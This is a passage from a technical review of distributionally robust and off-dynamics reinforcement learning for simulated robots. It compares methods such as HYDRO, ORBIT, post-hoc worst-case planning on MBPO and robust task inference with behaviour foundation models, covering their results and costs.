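To test the worst-case gap, Le Pham Van and colleagues replaced it with the classifiers of DARC, which compare the simulator with the unaltered target:

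| Alteration | HYDRO with the usual gap | HYDRO with the worst-case gap | RFQI without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, back motor range | 3,705 | 4,480 | 4,264 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 3,097 | 3,225 | 3,062 |
| Hopper, gravity | 980 | 1,858 | 1,374 |

When the usual gap replaced HYDRO's, adding the simulator made the policy worse than RFQI alone on two of the three robots. But the replacement both removed the worst case and switched from comparing the values of next states to comparing their probabilities, as DARC's classifiers do. Setting $\sigma=0$ in HYDRO's own gap and changing nothing else would show how much of the difference comes from the worst case.

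HYDRO's performance also depends on its settings. On Hopper under altered gravity, tightening the filter from its loosest to its strictest setting raised the return from 1,231 to 1,858. On Walker2d, the same change lowered the return slightly, from 3,335 to 3,187. HalfCheetah did best with 75% of each simulator batch, while Walker2d and Hopper did better with less. Le Pham Van and colleagues compared these settings on altered robots, which a user with only a small dataset could not do.

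HYDRO took 36 hours to train, only two more than RFQI. Le Pham Van and colleagues have released the code.

### What a free simulator adds

HYDRO collects new simulator data as its policy changes, whereas DROCO's source data are fixed. HYDRO can therefore correct overestimated action values as an online learner does, but only as accurately as the simulator allows.

A user can also change the simulator. Domain randomization trains one policy across many randomly altered simulators, so the policy is trained directly with stiff joints or heavy limbs. HYDRO uses one simulator with one altered body. Le Pham Van and colleagues object that randomization often needs a careful choice of which parameters to vary, but they don't include randomization in their tests. It is therefore unclear whether selecting transitions from one simulator is a better use of free access than varying the simulator.

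### Learning robustly through interaction alone

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can act in a source system but has no target data. They centre the uncertainty set on the source, so the radius has to cover the mismatch with the target as well as any later change. In the stride example, the radius has to be 0.5 instead of 0.3. Another action, which gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 in both systems, has a worst-case value of 4 with the larger radius and 6 with the smaller one. Even a small target dataset can therefore make a robust policy less cautious, because the learner can use it to decide where to centre the set.

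Liu and Xu prove that their algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, learns efficiently if the uncertainty set uses total variation, there is a fail state, and every distribution of next states is a mixture of $d$ basic distributions with known weights. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the average shortfall from the best worst-case return is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{H^2d^2}{\sqrt K}$$

This does not depend on the number of states. But with $H=10$ and $d=5$, and ignoring those factors, it takes about six million episodes to reduce the shortfall to 1, on a scale where returns cannot exceed 10. Liu and Xu use total variation because the duals for KL and chi-square sets are nonlinear in a way that can amplify errors from step to step.

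He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, ask when such learning is possible without a fail state. It is difficult because a state the robot rarely visits in training can become important after deployment. They measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio, roughly the largest factor by which a change of dynamics can raise the chance of visiting a state. If the training robot lands in a crouch once in a million episodes and the altered robot once in ten, the ratio is at least 100,000. A thousand training episodes would almost certainly contain no crouch.

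He and colleagues prove that every algorithm's data requirement must grow with this visitation ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard when the ratio has no upper bound. Their algorithm, ORBIT, handles total-variation, KL and chi-square uncertainty sets in problems with finitely many states and actions. It computes a worst-case Bellman target from the data so far, which guards against changed dynamics, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the learner revisits a state and action, which encourages it to explore what it has not tried. ORBIT's data requirement grows with the visitation ratio as slowly as any algorithm's can.

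A total-variation set can include dynamics that move the robot to states it never reaches in training, which makes the ratio infinite. Liu and Xu avoid this problem with a fail state, because the worst case always moves probability to that state and its value is already known.

These results apply when the learner has to reach each state by acting, but a simulator like MuJoCo can be set to a state directly. HYDRO could therefore start simulated runs from a crouch, although its pseudocode doesn't specify where runs begin. If the target data contain no similar posture, however, the models' predictions of what happens next will probably differ, and HYDRO's filter will discard the new transitions.

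## Adding robustness after training

A robust Bellman update trains the value function for the worst case within a chosen radius, so changing the radius means retraining, which takes hours. Two proposals from 2026 instead account for the worst case after training, without changing the trained networks. One does this each time the robot chooses an action, and the other does it once per task, when it picks a policy from a large family learned by a single model.

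### Planning against shifted predictions

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ordinary agent trained with MBPO. This algorithm acts in the system, fits an ensemble of dynamics models to what happens, and improves a policy and a value function $V$ inside those models. After training, the policy could control the robot on its own. Herremans and colleagues keep the models and $V$ as well, and use them to revise the policy's action at every step:

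1. Draw candidate action sequences, with the trained policy as the starting point.
2. For each action, predict the next state $\hat s$ and replace it by the worst state nearby, $\hat s+\delta$, where

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}V(\hat s+\delta)$$

3. Continue from the shifted state for up to $N$ steps, then add the discounted rewards and the value of the last state. Stop early if two models disagree by more than a threshold $h$.
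4. Give better sequences more weight, repeat the search seven times, carry out the first action and plan again.

One to three gradient steps are enough to find $\delta$. The rule in step 2 is the same pointwise worst case that DROCO's proofs use in training.

In the lean example, the planner would take the careful step with $\epsilon=0.05$ and the bold one with $\epsilon=0$. The same networks work with either radius, so an owner could raise it as the robot ages.

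With $N=1$, the calculation is a single robust Bellman update. This is not true of longer rollouts, because $V$ assumes that the robot is healthy from then on. Suppose two nearby states are worth 6 and 7 to a healthy robot but 5 and 2 to a worn one. The search picks the first state because its healthy value is lower, although the second is worse for the worn robot. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a guarantee, but expect healthy and worn values to give the same ranking often, since a fall that ends the episode is worth 0 in both cases.

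### Results on Hopper and Reacher

Herremans and colleagues trained five agents for each of two robots, Hopper and a simulated arm called Reacher. They then altered Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio. The planner lost less return than the MBPO policy alone in every case, including when two parameters changed at once. The paper shows these results only as curves.

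To isolate the effect of the worst-case shifts, they also ran the planner without them. The shifts alone often accounted for the improvement, but on Reacher, planning without them already helped considerably. A possible reason comes from *Inherently Robust Control Through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout*, which combines planning with maximum-entropy learning on the grounds that each should provide robustness by itself. MBPO's policy comes from soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method.

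The early-stopping rule was essential on Reacher, where the planner without it did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. On Hopper, looking further ahead helped until model errors took over beyond about 70 steps, and the tests used 40. Settings of 0.045 to 0.075 for the size $r$ of the shift worked well, while 0.12 lowered performance. (The paper's formulas use $r^2$ as the radius, so the chosen setting of 0.06 may mean a radius of only 0.0036.)

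Planning is slow. With $N=20$, each Hopper action took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds to plan, depending on the graphics card. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator's interface, lists the time between Hopper actions as 0.008 seconds. Even the fastest card was 11 times too slow for real time, and the 40-step rollouts in the tests probably took about twice as long. This delay doesn't affect the simulated robot because the simulation pauses during planning, but it would affect a real one. Planning for Reacher used only five steps and took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds.

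The agents also learned by interacting with the system. The Hopper agents trained for 125,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of movement, and the Reacher agents for 15,000. As their policies changed, the agents visited new states and collected data there, which was used to correct the models. Models trained offline on previously recorded data can't be corrected this way, so the planner would be searching for weak points in untested predictions. The results therefore support adding planning after training for agents that could practise on the unaltered system, but they don't show whether it would work for agents trained offline.

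### Planning with a model learned offline

There is some evidence for the offline case from a planner that averages over possible dynamics instead of taking the worst. RefPlan, from Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, learns its models from a fixed dataset. During a run it uses the transitions so far to update a belief about the system, then averages the best plans over samples from that belief. Jeong and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah with MAPLE, an offline policy that itself adapts to recent experience. LOOP is an earlier planner that does not keep such a belief. The figures are average returns:

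| Change after training | MAPLE alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
| Field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

Part of the gain comes from better control overall. RefPlan also raised the clean score of the same kind of policy by 35%, from 66.8 to 90.2, which is more than the 17% gain with a disabled joint. The gains on the slopes and the hill were far larger than 35%, so planning did add robustness there.

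Planning also helped in unfamiliar states. A conservative Q-learning policy for Walker2d scored 108.9 from its usual starting positions and 65.0 from states in the random dataset. RefPlan raised the latter score to 92.6. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also describes this kind of planning as especially useful in unseen states, because the search starts from the robot's current state. A worst-case planner with an offline model is therefore plausible, but neither paper tests one.

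### Choosing one policy from many

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* does work offline, though it learns from demonstrations and not rewards. It uses a behaviour foundation model, which holds a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, each indexed by a latent vector $z$ of 50 numbers. Pretraining uses exploratory recordings from one unaltered robot, without rewards. It produces two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how much $\pi_z$ will visit $s'$ in future, relative to how common $s'$ is in the data. For any reward $r$,

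$$z=\mathbb{E}_s[B(s)\,r(s)],\qquad Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

and $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest $Q$. If there are demonstrations but no rewards, the usual method, FB-IL, searches for the $z$ whose policy best reproduces the expert's actions.

The robust version, RBFM, keeps $F$, $B$ and the policy network fixed and changes only this search:

$$\min_z\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_T}\big[\ell_z(s)\big],\qquad \ell_z(s)=\|\pi_z(s)-\pi_D(s)\|^2$$

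Here $\pi_D$ is the expert, $\mathcal{T}$ is a total-variation set around the recorded dynamics, and $\rho_T$ describes which states the expert would visit under dynamics $T$. If no transition distribution changes by more than $\varepsilon'$, the distribution of visited states changes by at most $\gamma\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$. The simpler variant, RBFM-Light, therefore allows any change of up to $\varepsilon$ in the weights of the demonstrated states. By the total-variation dual, it solves

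$$\min_z\min_\lambda\Big\{\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\ell_z(s)-\lambda)_+\big]+\varepsilon\big(\max_s\ell_z(s)-\lambda\big)_++\lambda\Big\}$$

This moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight from the best-imitated states to the worst-imitated one. Suppose one vector copies the expert perfectly in 90% of states and has an error of 10 in the rest, while another has an error of 2 everywhere. FB-IL selects the first because its average error is only 1. The first vector's worst-case error is $1+10\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.9, which is greater than 2 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1, so RBFM-Light then selects the second. The experiments use $\varepsilon=0.8$, which puts four fifths of the weight on the worst state in each batch.

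RBFM-Heavy excludes weightings that no robot could produce, by requiring visits to each state to match the arrivals from earlier states. It weights each demonstrated transition by

$$w=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\tanh^{-1}\frac{2c}{\tau}\Big),\qquad c=\ell_z(s)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

In this formula, $Q$ estimates future imitation error, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights can vary. A transition with $c=\tau/4$ gets a weight of 1.55, and one with $c=-\tau/4$ gets 0.45. The algorithm updates $Q$ and $\tau$, then adjusts $z$ to reduce the weighted error, and repeats.

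In a deterministic simulator, this worst case would disappear if the algorithm solved its problem exactly. A $Q$ that predicted future error perfectly would make every $c$ zero and every weight 1, reducing the algorithm to FB-IL. In practice, $Q$ is a small network with 64 units per layer, so $c$ remains nonzero. RBFM-Heavy's robustness may therefore depend on the error in $Q$, as DR-SAC's may depend on its autoencoder.

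The objective also measures imitation error rather than reward. If the expert always takes the long stride, a policy that copies it exactly has no imitation error under any dynamics, even though the short stride is better on the worn robot. RBFM can make a policy copy the expert more evenly across states, but it does not train the policy to depart from the expert when the expert's behaviour no longer suits the robot.

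### Tests of robust task inference

The experiments cover four tasks for each of three simulated robots: Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. Pretraining used a million transitions, and each task had four demonstrations. The changes after training were large, with up to double the body mass for Walker, gravity tilted by up to 37 degrees for Quadruped, and motors weakened by up to 30% for Cheetah.

RBFM-Heavy had the highest return in most settings and FB-IL's return fell fastest, with RBFM-Light in between. The gap was clearest on Cheetah with added joint friction, where RBFM-Heavy could still run at moderate friction levels but FB-IL's return dropped to almost nothing. All three methods collapsed when Quadruped's motor commands were cut far enough. They also became unpredictable with only 100,000 pretraining transitions, and their ranking was consistent only at a million. As with the planner,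 the paper gives the returns only as curves.

Two other baselines, DRBC and BE-DROIL, train a separate policy for each task with a worst-case imitation objective. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced BE-DROIL, and RBFM-Heavy later applied BE-DROIL's objective to $z$.

| Method | Where the worst case enters | Time per task |
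|---|---|---|
| DRBC | Training of the policy | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | Training of the policy | 6 h 10 min |
| FB-IL | Nowhere | 1 min |
| RBFM-Light | Choice of $z$ | 5 min |
| RBFM-Heavy | Choice of $z$ | 10 min |

Pretraining takes another 14 hours, so RBFM-Heavy saves time over BE-DROIL from the third task onwards. Both RBFM variants also beat DRBC and BE-DROIL on Walker at every body mass tested. But the two baselines learn only from the demonstrations, without the million exploratory transitions, so this result doesn't show that accounting for the worst case works better after training than during it. The demonstrations also came from a behaviour foundation model, which favours methods that search among such a model's policies.

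The comparison with FB-IL is better controlled because all three methods use the same pretrained model, although FB-IL had 3,000 optimisation steps and the RBFM variants had 5,000.

### What remains adjustable

| | Robust Bellman update | Worst-case planning | Robust choice of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new radius | Retraining | None | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Work per action | One pass through the policy | A new search | One pass through the policy |
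| Changes the trained policy | Yes | No | No |

The user still has to choose a radius, and the two procedures described here both need test runs. Herremans and colleagues raised the radius until the return on the unaltered robot collapsed, tightened $h$ to compensate, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. The RBFM experiments used 0.8, chosen from a sweep on one altered Quadruped task where smaller values gave higher clean returns but steeper losses.

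Both methods can produce only a limited range of behaviour. RBFM can only choose among the policies in its family, so if none of them limps, changing the radius will not make the agent limp. The planner has more freedom because it searches over actions, but it starts from the trained policy and plans only 40 steps ahead, about a third of a second for Hopper.

Outcomes missing from the data are just as hard to recover after training. If a joint seizes, the planner's model still predicts that it will bend, and slightly shifting the predicted state does not reproduce a locked joint. RBFM only reweights demonstrated states, so a stumble that the expert never made does not affect $z$. Training-time methods often share this limit, although RFQI's assumed fail state can stand in for a fall that is not in the data.

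Supplying the missing outcomes requires data from altered systems. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, pretrain on 16 to 30 versions of an environment and infer the current one from a short recording. They report up to twice the return of the baselines. They also show that mixing the versions fails with a standard model, because it averages their futures and may learn a policy that suits none of them. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) continues training its model during deployment, using data collected after the change. Both methods can respond to the fault that occurred, whereas worst-case methods have to guard against many faults at once. However, worst-case methods need no recordings from a damaged robot.

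### During or after training

Robust training accounts for failures further ahead than a test-time planner does, because a robust Bellman update propagates the penalty for a fall back to every earlier decision, while the planner considers only falls within its horizon. The trained policy is also fast enough for a robot that needs a new action every few milliseconds. Adding robustness after training avoids the instability of training against an adversary. It also leaves the original policy unchanged, so the user can recover its performance under the original dynamics by switching the planner off.

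In *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024), the same team, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, added an adversary to MBPO during training. The resulting method, RMBPO, usually did better than MBPO on altered robots. Their later account of it, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, reports fewer episodes with low returns, but sometimes a lower return on the unaltered robot. Researchers could compare RMBPO directly with the post-hoc planner, because both build on MBPO and the team tested both on Hopper with altered torso mass and friction. But the 2026 paper compares the planner only with unmodified MBPO and with planning without the shifts, so it is unknown whether RMBPO or the planner makes Hopper more robust.
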